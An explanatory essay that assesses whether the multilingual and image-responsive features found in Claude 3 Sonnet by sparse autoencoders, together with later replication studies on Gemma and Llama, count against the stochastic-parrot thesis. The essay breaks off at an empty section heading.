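# Multilingual features in "Scaling Monosemanticity" as evidence against the stochastic-parrot thesis

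## The stochastic-parrot thesis and the argument against it

"Stochastic parrot" is a disparaging name for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The name implies that such a program strings words together by probability without grasping what they mean. The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the risks of building ever larger language models. Many people now use it as shorthand for the position that language models understand nothing.

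In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that one of the company's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, has internal components that respond to a single subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it comes up in English, in Japanese or in a photograph. This finding seems to count against the stochastic-parrot thesis, but whether it does depends on what exactly the thesis is and on several steps between the finding and that conclusion.

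### Language models, tokens and activations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model given the text "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability to every token it has, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To produce longer text, the software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

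The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The starting list for "cat" carries no information about the words around it. At each of many layers, the model then adjusts every list using the earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" may come to carry the information that a cat did the sitting. The lists the model computes at each layer as it reads a text are called activations. Activations are temporary and differ from one text to the next, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed when it runs.

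Developers first train the model on existing text, adjusting its weights so that, given the opening of a passage, it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Chatbots usually then go through fine-tuning, in which people or other AI systems rate whole answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that rates well. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, neither phase directly pressures the model to represent the world. If the model does come to represent the world, it is because doing so helps it predict text or please raters.

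### What the 2021 passage claims

Most of the 2021 paper concerns energy use, biased training data and misdirected research effort. The parrot passage comes in a discussion of why readers mistake machine-generated text for meaningful text. Older language models predicted each word from at most about five preceding words, and their output soon wandered off topic, while newer models stayed on topic for paragraphs. Bender and colleagues call the newer models' output only "seemingly" coherent because, in their view, readers supply the coherence. People in conversation have something they want to convey, rely on common ground that they know they share, and keep track of what the other person is thinking. Readers do the same with a writer they have never met, building a partial picture of who wrote the words and why. They also build that picture when the words come from a language model, even though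 no person wrote them.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model produces text without "communicative intent", a model of the world or a model of what the reader is thinking, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine has no ability to share thoughts. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how likely the forms are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

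Bender and colleagues make three claims here without separating them. Suppose a model receives the text "The Golden Gate Bridge connects San Francisco with" and outputs "Marin County".

The surface claim is that the model works only with statistics of word forms and has no internal states that represent what the words are about. If that is right, the model produced "Marin County" because those tokens tended to follow similar strings in training. It would have statistics about the words "Golden Gate Bridge" but no representation of the bridge itself, and it would use separate statistics for a Russian sentence about the bridge.

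The meaning claim is that nothing in the model links words to anything outside language. This could be true even if the surface claim were false. A model might have an internal state that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge under all its names in all languages, but that state might connect only to other words and not to the bridge itself.

The thesis also claims that the model has no communicative intent and no model of its reader's mind. On this view, it is not trying to tell anyone where the bridge goes, and it does not estimate whether the reader already knows. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest telling communicative intent from mere control over style or topic by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

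The reason they give in the passage supports some of these claims better than others. If training never involved sharing a thought with a listener, it is plausible that the model never learned to do so, which is the intent claim. It is much less clear why the lack of a listener should prevent a model from forming an internal state for a bridge. For the surface claim, they offer little beyond the description itself and a citation of experiments on BERT, a 2018 Google language model. BERT's scores on some tests of language understanding collapsed when researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. That is good evidence that BERT used shortcuts on those tests, but it does not settle what internal states BERT had, let alone what a later model has. Bender had published a proper argument for the meaning claim the year before.

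### Bender and Koller's argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020) set out that argument in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something external to language. They write it as

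M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to evoke. To understand is to get from *e* to *i*. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window. Intents can also concern abstract things such as bank accounts, or a world that exists only in the speaker's head, but they always concern something other than the words.

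They place a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, between the words and the intent. It pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, which stays constant across all its uses. A listener recovers *s* and then works out the intent *i* from the situation. For example, someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to work out that this means a pose with one hand inside the coat. Conventional meanings also connect to something outside language, because it must be possible to interpret them, for instance by testing whether they are true in a model of the world.

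Text supplies only the left-hand members of these pairs. Bender and Koller therefore argue that a system trained on text alone lacks the signal it would need to learn either relation, and that more text does not help because it adds only more left-hand members.

They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O cannot see the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at statistics. In time it learns to predict how B will answer A, and it notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and are roughly interchangeable. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A itself, posing as B.

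O handles small talk well because the messages mostly serve a social purpose and it only has to sound like B. Next, A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, but it may notice that B answered a similar message about mangos and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say the reply makes sense only because A gives it meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. Helping her takes some reasoning and invention, as well as a mapping from words to real objects, which O does not have. A would now discover the deception if she survived the bear.

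Bender and Koller typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots respond to that sort of question with usable advice, so the example no longer supports Bender and Koller. They also predicted that O's messages would inevitably diverge from those of a speaker who knows the world, because people keep finding new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That prediction has fared badly too. But good replies alone do not refute their argument from the definition of meaning, because someone who accepts the definition can always say that the octopus has become very good at passing for B.

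Three further points in the 2020 paper matter for what Anthropic found, and people who quote the octopus tend to leave them out.

In one thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with no connection between the two, and is then asked "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" They admit the test is unfair but say that is their point, because a system that had learned the meaning of English could answer such questions. They also allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of people interacting. Their argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. Claude 3 Sonnet takes images as input, and the version Anthropic studied had been fine-tuned, so it is arguably not the kind of system they had in mind.

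Bender and Koller also concede that the internal representations of neural networks reflect similarity of meaning, though they call this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". So the octopus, which groups coconuts with mangos, already has internal states more abstract than single words. Bender and Koller don't deny that these states exist, only that they are meanings, so the surface claim in its strict form goes further than their argument does.

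By the time Bender and Koller wrote, researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to link them. Bender and Koller write that if such systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They resolve this by accepting that accurate translation does not require understanding either sentence. They could similarly argue that a model's internal state can respond to one subject in several languages without the model understanding the text.

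### The argument from the features

Templeton and colleagues used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find features, which are directions in a model's activations. The argument against the stochastic-parrot thesis starts from these features.

1. Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to one subject across several languages and in images.
2. Shared surface form does not explain this, since the English name of the bridge, its Chinese name and a photograph of it have no characters in common.
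3. The model uses these features to produce its output.
4. A system with internal states of this kind has abstract concepts.
5. The stochastic-parrot thesis is, or implies, the claim that language models have no abstract concepts.

Therefore the thesis is false.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, premise 4 is philosophical, and premise 5 is an interpretation of Bender and colleagues.

The argument works only if "abstract concept" means the same thing in premises 4 and 5, and this is where it is most likely to fail. If an abstract concept is an internal state that picks out a subject however the text words it, premise 4 is close to true by definition, but premise 5 holds only for the surface claim. If it is a state that is about the actual bridge, premise 5 also holds for the meaning claim, but premise 4 then needs a theory of what makes an internal state about something. Neither definition makes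 the argument count against the intent claim, because a model could have a concept of a bridge without wanting to communicate anything.

Different people have supplied parts of this argument, and Goldstein and Levinstein come closest to making all of it. They argue from research on the internals of language models that these systems represent the world, and they conclude that the stochastic-parrots challenge fails. Their main example, though, is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. They also state the challenge differently from Bender and colleagues. They leave out the point about the missing listener, and in their version, models do not represent the world because their training only rewards predicting the next word.

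Premise 4 is easy to find in writing about the Anthropic work. Lee (2024), a technology journalist, headlined his article *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*. Anthropic's own publicity goes at least as far. Its *Interpretability info sheet* states that "the model understands the concepts" behind two of the features. The announcement of *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration built on the bridge feature, describes the features as "millions of concepts" in Claude's "mind" (the quotation marks around "mind" are Anthropic's).

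"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not draw this inference itself, and it neither mentions stochastic parrots nor cites Bender. Some of its wording does invite the argument. Templeton and colleagues write of "the model's understanding of bugs in code" and say they expected a model of Sonnet's size to have features showing "depth and clarity of understanding". But in their requirements for labelling a feature, "concept" refers to something in the text, which must reliably be present when the feature is active. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders, which had already produced readable features from a tiny one-layer model, would still work on a model that the public was using.

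## What Anthropic found inside Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because the individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Templeton and colleagues assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed ratio among the numbers in an activation. They also assume that the model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers because it uses directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If they are right, each activation is the sum of a few directions from a very large set, and a second network might be able to recover that set.

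*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) had found only simple features in a one-layer model, such as uppercase text, DNA sequences and surnames in citations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation *x*, a list of *D* numbers, and computes a strength for every feature:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights belonging to feature *i*, and cᵢ is a constant. The formula turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

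x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

The list dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and b is another constant. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x)|d₁| + f₂(x)|d₂| + f₃(x)|d₃| + …)

The part before the plus sign measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activation. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for every active feature in proportion to its strength. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |dᵢ|, because otherwise the autoencoder could make every strength tiny and every direction long, and get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Templeton and colleagues used 5, the default in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), after rescaling the activations so that their squared length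 averaged *D*.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the autoencoder had three directions, all of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) could be written using (0.6, 0.8) alone at a strength of 2, or using (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is smaller with the dedicated direction because the total strength is lower.

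If that activation usually occurs when a text mentions a certain bridge, (0.6, 0.8) is a feature for the bridge. Nobody gave the autoencoder a list of subjects in advance. It learned the direction because the combination recurs. People name the feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ at 0.2, the loss for using (0.6, 0.8) at strength *a* is (2 − a)² + 0.2a, which is lowest at *a* = 1.9, although the true strength is 2. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms their autoencoders.

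Anthropic trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where it expected to find abstract features. The sets of features, known as dictionaries, had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features therefore leave up to 35% of the variance at that layer unexplained.

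### The bridge in other languages and in photographs

The bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity, meaning how reliably the subject is present when a feature is active, by having Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of four features. The texts with strong activations all fitted the label well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened.

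The Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active far more often than it is strongly active. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger Robert_AIZI points out that Anthropic's own ratings classify the bridge as irrelevant to a typical text where the feature is active. He estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little because the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of the label, but the label describes the feature only when it is strongly active.

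The cross-language evidence comes from a single test, which Templeton and colleagues call "a basic check". They took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and removed any English in parentheses. In all six languages for which they print results (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek), the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

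The test uses only six sentences, all about one famous landmark, and has no sentences about other bridges in the same languages for comparison. Every sentence also contains the bridge's name. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese names translate "golden gate", while the Japanese, Korean and Greek ones mostly spell out the English sounds. The test therefore cannot distinguish a feature for the bridge from a feature for a list of the bridge's names. A feature for such a list would be much less interesting, but it would still count against the strict surface claim, on which the model should have only separate statistics for each string.

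Templeton and colleagues say that "many features are multilingual" but do not count them. They mention two others in passing. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features after the Golden Gate Bridge feature include one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for that word in the names of particular bridges, such as the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke". Another of the top five responds to phrases containing "Golden Gate". The model evidently represents both the wording and the subject at the same time and in the same layer.

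The photographs help answer the objection about names, because a picture of the bridge need not contain its name in any language. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text alone, yet the bridge feature is active on photographs of the bridge. Because some features are active on almost any picture, the researchers first discarded those also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on an image of the bridge, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

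Other features respond to odder combinations. One responds to discussions of software backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, and also to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. Templeton and colleagues chose their images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the images don't show how often a feature fails to respond to a relevant picture or responds to an irrelevant one.

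"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active when its subject is present. The team tried again two months later in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which the team asks readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for each of the four subjects whose features the original paper had highlighted. It found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that feature's sensitivity.

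The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly stayed inactive even when the snippet was plainly about their subject. The brain-science feature did not respond to a passage on why axons fail to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist-attraction feature did not respond to one on Angkor Wat. The team found other features that were active on the missed text and suggests that a family of features may share a broad subject, although this could not explain every clear miss. The bridge feature's results on the Wikipedia sentences still stand, but these misses are a reason to doubt that "the feature for X" covers all, or even most, of what the model represents about X.

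### Errors and addition in code

Features that respond to computer code are harder to explain than the Golden Gate Bridge feature if the model tracks only the surface form of text. One is active when the variable name "right" is misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python program. It is also active on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a programming language that looks very different from Python, but not on "turn rihgt" in English walking directions.

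The feature responds to more than typos in code. It also activates on division by zero, on a function called with an impossible input, and on programs that assert that 1 equals 2. These examples share no wording, and "1 / 0" contains no misspelling. The misspelling that activates the feature in code does not activate it in prose.

Steering, or forcing a feature to a chosen value while the model runs, gave matching results. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to three times its maximum, the model responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output a faulty program would have produced without its bug. When they also added the marker that opens a new line of code, the model rewrote the program with the bug fixed. They warn that this last result depends on the details of the prompt.

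To predict error messages this well across several programming languages, the model has to separate code that fails from code that runs, and the look of the code is a poor guide to that. This holds even if, as a sceptic could argue, the feature only tracks whether an error message is likely to come next, which is a fact about text.

A second code feature responds to functions that add numbers. It is active on the name "bar" when the program defines "bar" as addition, and inactive when "bar" means multiplication. In the most informative test, Templeton and colleagues compared two programs that both define "foo" as addition and "goo" as multiplication. The feature is active on "bar" in the program where "bar" calls "foo", and inactive in the one where it calls "goo". The programs differ by one letter, and both contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so the feature cannot just be responding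 to a nearby plus sign.

Anthropic also gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for the output. The model normally answers 2. When Anthropic set the addition feature to five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

Most code features are less general than this. Features for basic syntax that the team found with Python examples partly carried over to Java, a related language, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues suspect that more abstract features cover more programming languages, but the error feature was their only concrete example.

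### Steering and Golden Gate Claude

Steering the bridge feature works in the same way. The autoencoder splits the activation into the part it can rebuild and a leftover, and the researchers change a single feature in the rebuilt part. If the feature's direction has length 1 and they want it at strength *s*, the new activation is

x′ = x + (s − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

The leftover stays as it was, and the later layers carry on from x′. The researchers repeat this at every token.

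When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model's answer to "what is your physical form?" changed from saying it had none to "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". They had named the feature based on texts the model read, and the name correctly predicted what the model would write in conversations where the feature would otherwise have been off. This is better evidence than more matching texts would have been, because a feature could respond reliably to a subject without affecting the output.

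On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put a steered version of the model online called Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, saved a pretzel recipe in which the cook wipes away any fog and pours warm chocolate over the bridge. Anthropic took the model down after about 24 hours. The company stresses that it changed only the model's activations, and did not tell the model to play a part or train it on extra text about bridges.

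These demonstrations push the model into states it would never reach by itself. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually required setting a feature above its maximum observed value in ordinary text, perhaps because related features normally rise together and steering moves only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model usually broke down and repeated a single token. Steering therefore shows that later layers respond to the bridge direction in a way that fits its label, but not how much the feature contributes when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco. The paper's steering examples are also all in English, so they do not test whether the bridge feature affects what the model writes in Japanese or Greek.

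### Which features drive an answer

Ablation, setting a feature to zero, comes closer to showing what the model uses in normal operation. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento. For each active feature, they measured how much ablating it lowered the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the capital of New York.

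The five most important features were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which match the steps a person would go through. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

Few of these features were among the most active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength across the sentence, and the California feature ranked 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. In this example and one other, the correlation between a feature's strength and its effect was 0.12. A quick estimate that multiplies a feature's strength by how sensitive the answer is to its direction had a correlation of 0.81 with the true effect.

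In the other example, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The two features that most influenced its choice of "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Features for the words "be" and "alone" were also among the most active, but they affected the answer less.

The Wikipedia test is weaker than it looks because it ranked features by activation, and the Bryant example shows that a very active feature may have little effect on what the model writes next. Templeton and colleagues did not ablate the bridge feature on the Chinese or Russian sentence to see what the model could no longer do. Researchers have since run controlled experiments of this kind on other models.

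Some general evidence suggests that models use such features. In its April update, Anthropic reports that setting features to zero or doubling them in a small four-layer model harmed the model's predictions significantly more than chance would explain.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Templeton and colleagues say they chose the bridge feature and the three others they present first for being easy to interpret, and they call the Bryant sentence "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the features that mattered related only to the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps.

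Anthropic also tested 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each, then used the description to predict when it would be active. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. This suggests that interpretable features are common, but the test didn't measure how many are abstract or work across languages.

The dictionaries are also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a subject has a feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to cover a subject that occurs once in a billion tokens.

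The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, because 65% of its entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. These dictionaries can't be used to show that a model lacks a concept, since the model may represent a concept that has no feature of its own through a combination of others. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for New York State would together pick out New York City.

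The size of the dictionary also affects which concepts appear in it. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, which becomes two features in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Robert_AIZI looked for 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary in the published list for the largest, and found counterparts for only seven. A commenter replied that the list was probably not exhaustive, which would make that count too low. But Anthropic itself reported that the San Francisco feature splits, and this makes it difficult to treat any one feature as a unit that the model uses.

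Templeton and colleagues had no independent way to settle such questions. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction with few active features, which they described as only a stand-in for an interpretable account of the model. They did not know how best to balance accuracy and sparsity, or how to recognise a correct dictionary.

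## Whether the features track meaning and whether models use them

Anthropic's cross-language check used six sentences about one bridge, with no comparison sentences. Researchers have since run larger and better-controlled tests, mostly on models whose weights anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Outsiders can't examine Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so these tests can show whether language models in general have features of this kind, but not whether the bridge feature itself does what its name suggests.

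### One sentence in four forms

Serbian is useful for separating meaning from surface form because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) prepared 300 professionally translated sentences, each in English, Russian and both Serbian alphabets. Karne paired each sentence with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script.

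Karne ran these texts through Gemma 3 27B, recorded which features were active at the last token of each, and compared the sets using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This index is the number of features that two texts share divided by the number active on at least one of them. If each text activates 15 features and they share 8, then 22 different features are active in total and the index is 8/22, or 0.36.

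An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in language, alphabet and wording. The overlap between their features averaged 0.39 across the model's layers and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle ones. For an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one, the average was 0.13, or three or four shared features between two sets of 15. The overlap was higher when only the alphabet, wording or language changed, at 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, 0.63 between an English sentence and its English paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. The same pattern appeared in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

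This is much better evidence than the Wikipedia sentences provide. The unrelated partners control for features that respond to Russian in general or to the end of a sentence, so the extra overlap must come from the content, though it may come only from the topic. Karne compared paraphrases with sentences on unrelated topics, so features that do not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" could have produced the same result.

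Karne then tested sensitivity by taking features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and checking whether they were also active on other versions of the sentence. The test used only features whose labels, written by a language model, described content. At layer 53 of 62, the features were inactive on 7.3% of the English paraphrases, 15.4% of the Russian originals and 30.1% of the Serbian versions, about four times the English rate. The gap between English and Serbian was much smaller at layer 16, where the rates were 14.8% and 21.0%.

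The selection favours English and Russian, which exaggerates the gap with Serbian, as Karne acknowledges. But this bias cannot explain why, at layer 53, the features missed 34.6% of sentences in Serbian Cyrillic but only 25.6% in Serbian Latin. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every form except Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suspects the features are least reliable in the forms rarest in the training text. A more general feature may also have been active instead of the missing one.

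These misses show that surface form affects whether the features activate. But the features were still active on about two thirds of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences, and a model with only separate statistics for each string would not be expected to reuse them there.

### Removing and replacing shared features

Overlap shows that features respond to the same content, but not that the model uses them. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested for such use by ablating features for grammatical number, gender, tense and similar categories. They studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, built to be multilingual.

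For each category in each language, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the category from the model's middle-layer activations, then found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. These sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When the team ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the Llama classifiers' performance fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64%.

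The classifiers are not part of the language model, so this shows where the information is, not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, Brinkmann and colleagues steered the shared features during translation between English, French, German and Turkish, and report that they could precisely change the grammar of the output. That is good evidence of use, but a sceptic can easily object that plurals and past tenses are partly matters of form.

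In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

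According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full paper on this work, the researchers also changed each part of the process separately, replacing opposite with synonym, "small" with "hot", or one language with another, and the swaps worked well. This is a stricter test than making a model talk about a bridge, because each swap should produce a particular answer. Replacing "small" with "hot", for instance, should give the word for "cold" in the language of the question. The test still covers only one kind of question, with very common words.

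Other experiments suggest that models handle content and the choice of language partly separately. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that after a single French feature was ablated in Gemma 3, the model largely stopped producing French but still understood it, and its general reasoning score did not suffer. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature in a Gemma model switched its output from English to another language with up to 90% success.

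Ablating language-specific features also tends to affect only one language. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that ablating two features specific to a language in Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text in that language and barely affected the others. Ablating the English features did almost nothing, possibly because the model mixes information about English with general concepts. By contrast, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that ablating the components that languages share disrupted all the languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar division in models trained on different mixtures of languages. The representations were nearly identical across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in the later layers.

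The researchers conclude from the French experiment that steering a feature biases a model's output without changing its knowledge. If so, Golden Gate Claude shows that the bridge feature influences the topics of the model's output, but it doesn't show that the feature contains the model's knowledge of the bridge.

### Similar features that do different work

A feature could be active in two languages and still affect the model's output differently in each. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this using school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. For features that were active in two languages on the same problem, they replaced the values in one language with those from the other and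 measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the features are interchangeable, the swap should change these probabilities very little.

Sharing varied widely between the five models. In Gemma 3 4B, 87–96% of the active features were the same in two languages, while in Llama 3.2 3B only 4–6% were. In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, sharing rose from 11–15% to 50–62% in deeper layers. Bogdanov and Huang compared the solutions at positions counted back from the end, where two separately written solutions may have reached different steps. That could lower the overlap, but it would not explain why Gemma's is so much higher than Llama's.

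They also trained a second set of autoencoders with an extra reward for activating similar features on the same problem in different languages. The features became more similar at nearly every layer of every model. Swapping them became less disruptive at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama and none of 16 in Gemma, where it became more disruptive. Similar activation therefore doesn't reliably indicate that two features have the same function.

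The shared features still carried some meaning, since in 86% of comparisons, values from the same problem in another language disrupted the model less than values from a different problem did. The figure was 71% for the ordinary autoencoders alone, so some of the features they found in both languages may have had little to do with the particular problem.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, found an even larger gap between the features that are active and those the model uses. They looked for features that start Gemma 2 translating, using four combinations of source language, target language and language of instruction. Twenty-two features passed their selection tests in all four. Only one of these consistently improved translation scores when doubled and lowered them when ablated. In Gemma 3 they also found 22 recurring features, and only one behaved this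 way.

The feature that did work in Gemma 2 had the same effects in all 23 language combinations that Nguyen and colleagues tried, including Chinese to Japanese with instructions in Chinese. Anthropic's English-only steering examples did not provide this kind of evidence. The other 21 features may still affect the model's output in other ways, because the search looked at fixed places in translation prompts, where a feature might be active for some reason unrelated to starting a translation.

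### The steering results on Llama

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. They found a feature in layer 18 that activated on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee, but it missed some specialised words such as "portafilter" and "ristretto".

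Steering the feature also had the expected effect. The unmodified model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. With the feature turned up, it wrote about drinking coffee black or with a little milk. Turning the feature down changed the model's description of a Swedish breakfast item grown in Brazil from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

Other attempts were much less reliable. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering in late ones had little effect. The right strength also varied between features. When Ronge and colleagues applied a tennis feature at a strength of 1, the model named soccer instead of baseball as its favourite sport and didn't mention tennis. At a strength of 2, it discussed tennis but then moved on to other sports.

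Some features depended on context in ways their labels did not reveal. One labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" by itself. Five coffee features in layer 18 had different labels, but the researchers could not tell them apart using words chosen to suit each label. Another feature supposedly responded to climate change but was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

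The coffin in the title comes from a layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee". The feature responds to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This is just the kind of feature the surface claim would predict, although its label suggests that it tracks meaning. However, layer 29 is near the end of the 32-layer model, where features for particular pieces of output text are less surprising than in the middle.

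Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so they cannot estimate how common such failures are. Their dictionaries were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and the model they studied may be less capable than Claude 3 Sonnet. They did reproduce the basic phenomenon, but the failures they found show that a few successful demonstrations are not enough to establish that features in general are reliable.

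### Autoencoders on random networks

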